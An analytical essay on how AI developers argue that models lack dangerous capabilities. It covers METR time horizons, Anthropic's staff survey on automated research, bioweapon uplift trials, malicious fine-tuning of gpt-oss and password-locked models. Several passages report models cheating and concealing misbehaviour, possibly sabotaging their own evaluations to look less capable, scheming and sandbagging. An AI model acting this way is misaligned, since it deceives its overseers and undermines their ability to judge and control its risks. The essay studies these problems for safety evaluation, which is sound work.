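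METR also gave more attention to the model's behaviour. It described the open cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour as partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported them, which suggests that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. METR added that it might become more worried if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. It still considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control in current models, but expected alignment to matter more as models improve.

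### What task length leaves out

The METR author's note lists limits that the measure would have even with longer tasks. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people, so a 5-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 5 hours. People also can't necessarily hand over every task shorter than 5 hours, because some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't measure horizons at such high success rates, because estimating a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

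Horizons are similar in mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. A reduction of that size would cut GPT-5's horizon from 214 minutes to between 2 and 5 minutes. This suggests that the margin for rogue replication was wider than the one for automating AI research, since a system sustaining itself online would have to use websites designed for people. Relying on this difference for long would be unwise, because the model's perception might improve quickly or someone might sell it access to the same services through a programming interface.

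Very long horizons are hard even to define. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. In the note's example, a 3-year horizon could mean that a model can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job without feedback. METR has no tasks that would distinguish these two abilities.

Most of the tasks are also tidier than real work, with clear instructions and little background to learn. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that METR's chart therefore badly overstates what models can do. His evidence includes figures from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of the company's real research tasks lasting 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of 4 to 8 hours, the rate rose from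 13% to 35%.

Fitting METR's curve roughly to these figures, by treating every task in a group as having the group's geometric midpoint length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. These horizons are far shorter than the benchmark results for leading models, as Naam contends, but they doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's own trends. Naam emphasises the 80% horizon, which he finds grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. The 80% figure may be the better guide to the danger of models replacing researchers, since that requires reliability.

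A developer couldn't put 2 hours 15 minutes into the margin calculation and keep T at 20 hours. METR chose 20 hours as a safe benchmark result partly because it expected performance on real work to be worse. The danger level for real research tasks would be lower too, and nobody has said how much lower. Measurements of real work could still eventually support a better argument than the old tests, because they are closer to the outcome that matters and less likely to run out of difficult tasks.

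METR has been moving in a similar direction. For its September review of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five selected tasks, including one that tested conceptual reasoning. On 20 November it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review account, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

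These failures could support a new inability argument about automated AI research, since a system that can't choose worthwhile experiments would still need people to direct it. The argument would need a range of easier judgement tasks to show how far the models are from succeeding.

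## Claude and automated AI research: a margin judged by a staff survey

Like METR, Anthropic was running out of difficult tests. In February 2026 it had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could replace a junior AI researcher. The model had already passed most of the tests Anthropic had designed to rule this out. Anthropic still concluded that the model could not do the job, mainly because of a survey of 16 of its own staff.

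### Why this threshold affects every other margin

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes Opus 4.6's abilities and safety tests, uses two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches "AI R&D-4" when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and "AI R&D-5" when it can dramatically speed up AI progress. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model at the lower threshold needed strong protection against theft, which Opus 4.6 already had. It also needed an "affirmative case", a written argument that the company had acceptably reduced the risks of the model pursuing its own goals.

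Automated research is dangerous mainly because of what it could lead to. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated the same month, it could give one country or company a sudden lead in military technology, or speed up AI progress so much that many other risks arrive at once.

Every capability argument includes an allowance for growth in ability, and faster AI research makes that allowance too small. Suppose a model is three doublings short of a dangerous level and ability doubles every four months. The developer has a year before a successor reaches that level, but only six months if AI doubles the pace of progress. A developer that based its allowance for cyberattacks on past trends would also have to revise it.

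### What the automated tests could still show

Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a set of machine-learning problems and a second set of small research projects based on its researchers' own work. For each, Anthropic chose a score below which it could be confident that a model was not at AI R&D-4. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 100-fold | 190-fold, or 427-fold with experimental scaffolding |
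| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4-fold | 34-fold |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot | Score of 12 | 21.99 |
| Forecast a data series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex tests | 90% | 65.8% |
| Small research projects, combined score | 0.6 | 0.61 |

Passing these tests doesn't prove that a model can do a researcher's job, which also involves choosing problems and working with other people. But Anthropic could no longer use the tests as evidence that the model couldn't do the job, and decided to discontinue the first set. The two failures in the table are weak evidence that it couldn't, since a model could be poor at forecasting and still replace many researchers.

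The result for low-level code also shows how much a test can understate a model's ability. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speed-up takes a person about 8 hours and a 300-fold one about 40 hours. Better scaffolding therefore raised the model's result from the equivalent of just under 8 hours of human work to more than 40. By the earlier accounting, the elicitation shortfall on this task was at least a factor of five, and Anthropic found it only because it happened to try another scaffold. Anthropic took this as a sign that current tools were limiting the model's performance.

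Another problem with the measurements was that Anthropic's staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 itself to fix the software that tested it and to analyse the results. A model with hidden goals could have used that access to make itself look less capable. Anthropic found no evidence of such goals and did not think the risk was significant, but acknowledged that teams in a hurry may accept code they don't fully understand.

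### Sixteen people and one question

The survey asked staff whether Opus 4.6, given better scaffolding and tools, had a more than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven of the 16 thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five people who had given the more worrying answers. Some of their answers had seemed inconsistent; for example, they also doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic reported that each of the five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It summarized the survey by saying that 0 of 16 believed the model could meet the threshold.

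In their comments, staff said the model could not manage an ambiguous week-long project by itself, did not understand the organisation's priorities, and struggled to change its plan when it learned something new. They also said it lacked "taste" in finding simple solutions. Several thought it had enough "raw power" for the job, and with some guidance it sometimes finished a junior researcher's week of work in less than a day. Separately, in Anthropic's own projects, the model failed a significant number of tasks that a junior researcher would have found straightforward.

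Anthropic defended relying on staff opinion on the grounds that studying the model's effect on real work could be more accurate than building another fixed set of tasks, and that assessments of other risks already depend on expert judgement. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Claude, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this one included people in infrastructure and maintenance. Anthropic recognised the disadvantage that people who use a model less know less about what it can do.

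Anthropic placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone" where "the margin to the threshold is unclear", and expected that models could well cross the threshold in the near future. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) explained in the change log of its policy that ruling out the threshold had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like". Publishing the report was a sensible response to a narrow margin, because the company's precautions no longer depended entirely on the survey being right.

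### What METR accepted and what it didn't

Anthropic's *Risk Report* used the same survey to support the broader claim that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was "very low". The reasoning was that a model unable to replace a junior researcher is even further from replacing a whole research organisation. That gap gives the argument some extra margin.

METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and published two versions of its review in May. The original covers the report as written, and the updated one accounts for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. In both, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. If METR had relied on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

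The updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) focuses on the survey. The lowest answer available to staff was "unlikely", which meant any chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported a unanimous answer of "unlikely". METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", for a chance below 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

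METR also doubted that staff could judge such a question accurately. In its trial, described earlier, programmers had misjudged how AI tools affected their speed. Staff had to predict what a model could do with tools that did not exist yet, which is harder still. The survey's wording may also have influenced their answers. They read in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

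Contacting only the five respondents who gave worrying answers could have biased the result in the same direction. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone strongly. But some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the question, perhaps by judging the model as it was rather than as it would be with better tools. Nobody asked them, so the follow-up could only lower the number who thought the model was close.

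The original review also found that one of the five had never said the chance was below 50%. Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no, so the accurate result was 15 out of 16, with one unknown. This changes the evidence only slightly, but readers of the system card could not have discovered it.

METR's most important objection was that AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it, whereas Anthropic had tried to show only that the model could not fully automate it. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, a few people choosing the direction could make progress much faster. The extra margin between a junior researcher and a whole organisation may therefore be smaller than it looks. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons research.

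METR used evidence from outside the report to reach its own conclusion. It had measured Opus 4.6's time horizon and tested the model on other programming tasks, and by then the public had been using the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic also gave METR private information, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found useful but insufficient.

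The months of public use are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but a developer can't have such evidence when it decides whether to release a model. When METR's review appeared, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. METR's independence was also limited because Anthropic could veto publication, though it requested no redactions. METR wants to remove the veto from future reviews.

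### An earlier warning about the same method

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had similarly criticized the evaluations of the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. He agreed that the model was very probably below the threshold, but said he would have been much less sure from the system card alone. He relied partly on METR's results and on the assumption that the model was not a large jump from its predecessors.

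For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had treated the threshold as ruled out if most of the staff it surveyed thought the model could not automate a junior researcher's job, and most thought the model made them less than three times as productive. Greenblatt objected that a majority was far too low a standard. He argued that if even a quarter of staff believed the model could do the job, that would be substantial evidence that it could.

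Five of the 16 people surveyed about Opus 4.6 (31%) initially gave answers on the worrying side. By Greenblatt's standard, the survey supported the claim of inability only after the follow-up conversations. This time, Anthropic had not decided in advance how many such answers would be too many.

Greenblatt suggested tasks that take a person a week or two, surveys of staff who had used the model for longer than that, and publication of the exact questions. Longer tasks would help most, because they would show whether the weaknesses staff described were real. He also thought Anthropic was probably evaluating its models better than most other companies. He thought it would be fairly reasonable for a company to say openly that good evaluation was too hard and that it was making its best guess.

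### From thresholds to overall risk

Later in February, Anthropic replaced the policy under which it had made this judgement. The old policy required a specified level of safeguards for any model that crossed a capability threshold, and it committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The new one, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

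The new policy still has capability thresholds, but it requires a Risk Report every three to six months in which Anthropic assesses its models and safeguards together. This helps with inability arguments because an overall assessment lets a company admit that it is unclear whether its model has crossed a threshold, whereas a yes-or-no rule gives it a strong incentive to find that the model is just below.

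It also means the developer faces milder consequences if an inability argument fails. For automated research, Anthropic's February rating of "very low" rested entirely on what the model could not do. Anthropic said that if it became less confident of this, its Risk Reports would have to be more comprehensive. At the new threshold, Anthropic plans stronger security, closer monitoring of its own development work and outside review, but it says it can't guarantee how safe AI at that level would be.

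The threshold for automated research also changed. A model now meets it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This is closer to AI R&D-5 than to the work of a junior researcher, so a model in the gray zone under the old definition could be well below the new threshold with no change in its abilities. However, Anthropic kept a separate category for sabotage, which covers part of what the lower threshold was for.

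Anthropic clarified in April that the new definition meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity, as some readers had thought. The difference mattered because the people surveyed in February gave a median estimate that Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity. If those estimates were accurate, the model would already have been at the threshold under the productivity reading.

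A doubling of the pace of progress is closer to the real danger than a comparison with a junior employee, but it is harder to test for. A developer can give a model research tasks before release, but can measure the pace of progress only after the model has been in use for some time. METR recommended tracking earlier signs, such as improvements in training efficiency and spending on research inputs.

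### Leading a quarter of the work without doubling the pace

By August 2026, Anthropic had become less confident that it was still below the threshold, according to SiliconANGLE. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, the company's best tests had saturated and it now rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its February report.

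In September, in a post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. This figure measures the share of work Claude leads under human supervision, rather than the effect on how fast AI improves, so it is consistent with a pace that has not doubled.

Suppose the 26% is a share of working time and Claude finishes that work instantly. If people do the remaining 74% no faster than before, the whole takes 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. But Claude also helps with the remaining work. If it makes people 1.5 times as fast at that work, the total speed-up is about 2 times.

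These assumptions are generous to Claude, since supervised work takes time. Faster research also doesn't speed up progress by the same amount, because experiments must wait for computing power and improvements may become harder to find. So the figures are compatible, but they don't show that the threshold is far away.

Anthropic produced both figures itself, and used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. Outsiders would find the doubling hard to check, because they would need to know how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. METR's rough estimate is that Anthropic's pace had about doubled by October 2026, but more computing power or staff could explain some of that increase, and only the part caused by AI counts towards the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic had the power to request an outside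 review of the August report but had not done so.

The remaining inability is also narrower than the one staff described in February. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals. That is close to the situation METR had warned about, in which AI runs the experiments and people only choose the direction.

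### Will companies replace the argument with a stronger one?

Once a developer can no longer show that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, it needs other reasons to think the model is safe. Greenblatt argued in early 2025 that companies are unlikely to find convincing reasons in time. He considered AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. A "high-assurance" safety case for such AI might, for example, show that the total risk of an existential catastrophe from the company is below 0.25%. He estimated that a company that built such AI within four years would have less than a 20% chance of making that case.

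One obstacle is that the company would have to protect the model's weights from the most capable governments. The other is scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. Greenblatt thought that even unusually favourable evidence might leave a 3% chance of scheming. Controls would then have to cut the risk about twelvefold, and he saw a reasonable chance, perhaps 40%, that the company could not achieve even a tenfold cut without becoming uncompetitive.

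Automated research could also speed up safety work. Greenblatt estimated that, on optimistic assumptions, earlier AI systems might add the equivalent of six years of work before the most powerful ones arrived. But about five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need a safety case themselves.

He also expected companies to continue without one. A pause long enough to solve these problems would probably leave a company behind the frontier, and he thought a more responsible developer often shouldn't pause, because it could use its models to reduce the risk from others. Anthropic's new policy a year later gave a similar reason for not making commitments alone. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people, but pointed out that the company had always been able to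 revise them.

The best reply comes from *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI. It argues that honesty about a company's constraints is, on balance, better than commitments the company won't follow, though the result depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies react. This accepts much of Greenblatt's prediction but leaves a use for weaker safety arguments. METR's review, for example, did not stop a release, but it exposed a miscounted answer and a gap in the reasoning, and it told Anthropic how to improve the next survey. Greenblatt also accepts that analysing risk can be worthwhile when a company will go ahead anyway, especially if the work can produce clear evidence of danger.

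Anthropic's policy leaves the stronger standard to outside bodies, who would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Without such a body, the developer decides how much doubt to accept about its own model.

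## Biological weapons: uplift trials and worst-case fine-tuning

Developers can investigate whether an amateur with a chatbot could make a biological weapon by comparing how well people do with and without a model's help, or by training the model to be as dangerous as possible and testing the result. A staff survey would provide little evidence about this. The trials in this section measure uplift as a ratio rather than as a rise to a higher tier of attacker, so a group that scores 50% with the model and 25% without it has an uplift of 2.

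### The threshold Anthropic could not rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it had not applied to any earlier model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but had been unable to rule it out.

Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain or make such a weapon and use it. It reached the higher one, which required ASL-4 safeguards, if it could substantially help a state weapons programme of moderate means.

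Anthropic tested the lower threshold partly with a planning exercise. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
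| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. That was reasonable with such small groups. If the internet group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 2.8 with no change in the Opus 4 group's score, and a difference that small could easily happen by chance. With the internet group at 25%, even perfect plans would have meant an uplift of only 4, which may be why Anthropic also expressed its upper mark of 5 as a "raw uplift" of 0.8.

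Other results were mixed. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold, and a score above 80% as a sign that it had. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern and one fewer than an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Every participant in the planning exercise made critical errors, so even the better plans fell short of being workable. But some outside testers said that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

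The higher threshold was easier to rule out. Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on the relevant tests, and a biosecurity expert who questioned Opus 4 for two days thought it unlikely to give other experts a worrying amount of help. Anthropic concluded that the model was still far from this threshold. Anthropic gave little weight to one test that had no clear pass mark, because comparing each model only with the one before can hide a gradual approach to the danger level.

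### How a missing margin counts as a crossed threshold

Anthropic explained that its policy at the time required stronger safeguards for a model that had reached a threshold or that the company had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" it. Because Anthropic had not established that margin, the model needed the stronger safeguards, even though nobody knew whether it had reached the threshold.

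On the invented scale used earlier, with a threshold of 60 points and allowances of 30, a model that scores 35 has a margin of only 25. The model may well be harmless, but the developer can't show that and must protect it as if it had scored 65.

The rule makes sense because a model without the safeguards it needs could help someone make a weapon, while unnecessary safeguards use some extra computing power and block some legitimate questions. Tests also take longer to interpret as a model approaches a threshold, and a company that waited for a clear answer would have to delay the release or take the risk in the meantime.

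Once the stronger safeguards are in place, though, the company has less reason to find out whether it needed them. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the safeguards if the model was below the threshold. Its safety argument now relied on controlling the model rather than on the model's inability to cause a catastrophe. The argument depended on other AI models that screened conversations for help with biological weapons, and on more than 100 security measures against theft of the weights. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot rely on either kind of safeguard.

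### Training gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could fine-tune such models to cause harm and that OpenAI would have no way to add safeguards or revoke access. So before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model itself to test whether an attacker could get it to reach "High" in biology, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. That level is close to Anthropic's lower threshold.

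Testing the model as released would have been misleading. It scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After the additional training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this training "malicious fine-tuning". They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero. They also trained it to answer biology questions using a web browser. The training data included laboratory procedures with mistakes inserted by another OpenAI model, o3, because finding such mistakes was the skill in which gpt-oss trailed experts most.

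Clymer and colleagues' objection to reinforcement learning, that it can't strengthen an ability that never appears, has less force here, since gpt-oss could already do much of what the tests asked. (The next section examines how reliably fine-tuning brings out an ability.)

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. This assumption is demanding because the best-funded attackers it covers could afford as much computation as OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b, and would lack mainly OpenAI's expertise. That training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at $2 an hour.

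The table compares the fine-tuned model with human experts.

| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 63% (80th percentile) and 80% (consensus) | Above the lower figure, below the higher |
| Mistakes in published procedures | 42% (median) and 54% (consensus) | Below both |
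| Mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

The model had a good deal of knowledge, and the case for its inability rested mainly on its weakness at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Using more computation, by having the model answer each question many times and taking the most common answer, did not improve its scores on two of the tests. OpenAI had removed or reduced some biological material in the original training data, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model trained on twice as much of that material. This suggests that an attacker would not quickly gain much by putting the material back, though Wallace and colleagues list this among the methods that might still work. They also used simple scaffolding and fairly small sets of training data, so their results may not show the worst case.

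### Below o3, but how far below the threshold?

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which it had judged to be below High. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two were about equal on average.

This comparison supports the claim that gpt-oss was below the threshold, but it does not establish a wide margin, because o3 had little margin itself. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's method, described o3 as close to High and noted that it had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all except the test of mistakes in published procedures. In July, less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had treated its ChatGPT Agent model as High in biology. If OpenAI had applied Anthropic's rule, it might have struggled to show that gpt-oss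 was "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

The threshold was also hard for outsiders to examine. METR asked for clear criteria for a High rating, including which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it made a holistic judgement and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", but did not share them. Without the value of T, readers can't calculate the margin. It is also unclear what one of the published baselines measures, because the model card describes 54% on the published procedures as the experts' consensus score, while Wallace and colleagues describe it as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

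OpenAI asked METR only for recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask whether it should release the weights. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones and part of the sixth, the request for criteria. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all its outside reviewers and acted on 11. The review improved the evidence, because OpenAI followed the reviewers' advice to add training data on faulty procedures and a test that the model could not have seen before. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication and had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft.

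OpenAI's other argument was that gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model, such as DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking, scored close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. On the SecureBio tests, gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model. OpenAI did not fine-tune its competitors' models for harm, so the real difference was probably smaller.

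This is an argument about marginal risk, the extra danger from one more release. It was probably the better of OpenAI's two arguments, since an attacker could have done almost as much without gpt-oss. But every developer can make the same argument in turn, and the small increases in risk add up, as they could under the European Code. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

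An open-weight release needs a wider margin than any other because people can keep using the weights indefinitely. OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with the methods of August 2025, but people will be able to apply the methods of 2028 to the same weights. OpenAI's assumptions also left out attackers with more resources, such as METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result for others to build on.

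### A randomised trial in a laboratory

Written tests can't show whether a novice could carry out the work by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use it with the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

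The participants worked in a real laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Three of these tasks formed the core sequence. The participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

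Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79. If the models had made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would have occurred by chance about 76% of the time.

Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less confidence than a planned one.

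Claude Opus 4, which had raised scores by a factor of two and a half in Anthropic's planning exercise, was among the models available in this trial. The two studies measured different things, but together they suggest that a large improvement in written plans leads to a much smaller improvement in laboratory work. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos show manual techniques.

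### Why "no significant difference" is not inability

A result is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce it. If a trial finds no significant difference, either the model does not help or the trial was too small to detect the help it gives. An inability argument needs evidence that distinguishes between these two explanations.

This trial was too small to do so. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group would finish the core sequence, but far fewer did. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

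The 95% confidence interval for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, is more informative than the finding of "no significant difference". Given the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, the interval covers true success rates with a language model from about 1.6% to 17%. So if 1,000 novices tried the same tasks, about 66 would succeed with the internet alone, and the trial doesn't rule out as many as 172 succeeding with a language model.

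Whether that is acceptable depends on a threshold that someone should set before the trial. The upper limit of 2.62 is just below Anthropic's figure of 2.8, but the comparison is rough because Anthropic chose that figure for its own analysis and Hong and colleagues did not design their trial to test it. A stricter developer might accept an uplift of no more than 1.5. With a success rate of 6.6% in both groups, bringing the upper limit down to 1.5 would require about 660 people per group, more than eight times as many as took part.

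The participants may also have got less help from the models than a determined attacker would. They had four hours of training in using them, worked alone, and could not study the tasks outside their sessions. In the group with models, 40% never uploaded a picture. The trial was therefore a fair test of what ordinary novices could do that summer, but a poor guide to the worst case, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge.

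In other ways, the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. These conditions helped both groups, so their effect on the success rates is clearer than their effect on the ratio between them.

The result also applies only to the models of mid-2025. GPT-5 became available on day 28 of the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The models in the trial often gave wrong answers on the task that required the most design work. Later models may make fewer such errors, though they may help less with manual skill. Hong and colleagues point out that better tools and more experienced users could also change the result. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026, so a developer who relied on this one would have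 to assume that a year of progress in AI had not changed the result.

### Where Anthropic's findings stand in late 2026

Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1, which resembles the old lower threshold, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

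In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1. It treats Opus 5 as if it does, because Opus 5 is more capable than earlier models that it already treated that way, and it has since done the same with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic therefore no longer relies on the inability argument at this level, though it has not shown that the argument is false. It rates the remaining risk as "low but still not negligible", a rating that depends on filters, monitoring and protection of the weights.

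The inability argument can still be made only at CB-2, where the margin looks small. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 did not cross the threshold partly by comparing it with Claude Mythos 5. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on automated tests, but other evidence indicated that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in this field. The comparison can show only that Opus 5 is no closer to the threshold than Mythos 5. In June, Anthropic had said that its decision to place Mythos 5 below CB-2 was much less clear than its decisions about earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

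The wording of the threshold affects that decision. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to concern help to moderately resourced teams with expert support, and Anthropic calls the change a clarification. But a model can help experts a lot without being able to replace them, so it might meet the old description and not the new one.

Anthropic later decided that Claude Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the public evidence, points out that this decision depends heavily on evaluations carried out by people. These can catch things that automated tests miss, but they are slow. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and the one for Opus 5 on 24 July. An eight-week laboratory trial of Opus 4.8 that began the day its card appeared would have ended one day before the Opus 5 card was published.

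## Password-locked models: whether a failed test shows a missing capability

An inability argument rests on tests that a model fails, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't bring out the ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set lower bounds on what a model can do, but not upper bounds. They think more thorough testing would not remove this limit.

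Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo. On one benchmark it exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common software memory error. With better scaffolding in a later project, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. A safety case based on the first result would have understated the model's single-attempt success rate by a factor of 14.

The objection is weaker for misuse than for a system acting alone. Attackers can use only the abilities they manage to bring out, so evaluators only need to be better at this than the attackers. Evaluators may have that advantage if they can fine-tune the model and attackers can't, but they lose it once the weights are public or stolen. A system pursuing its own goals, however, might use abilities that no human tester has found.

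The usual reply is that a model probably lacks an ability if it still fails after fine-tuning on good examples. Clymer and colleagues included this fine-tuning step in their framework in March 2024, before anyone had systematically measured how well it worked. Two months later, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) reported an experiment that measured this.

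### Hiding an ability and getting it back

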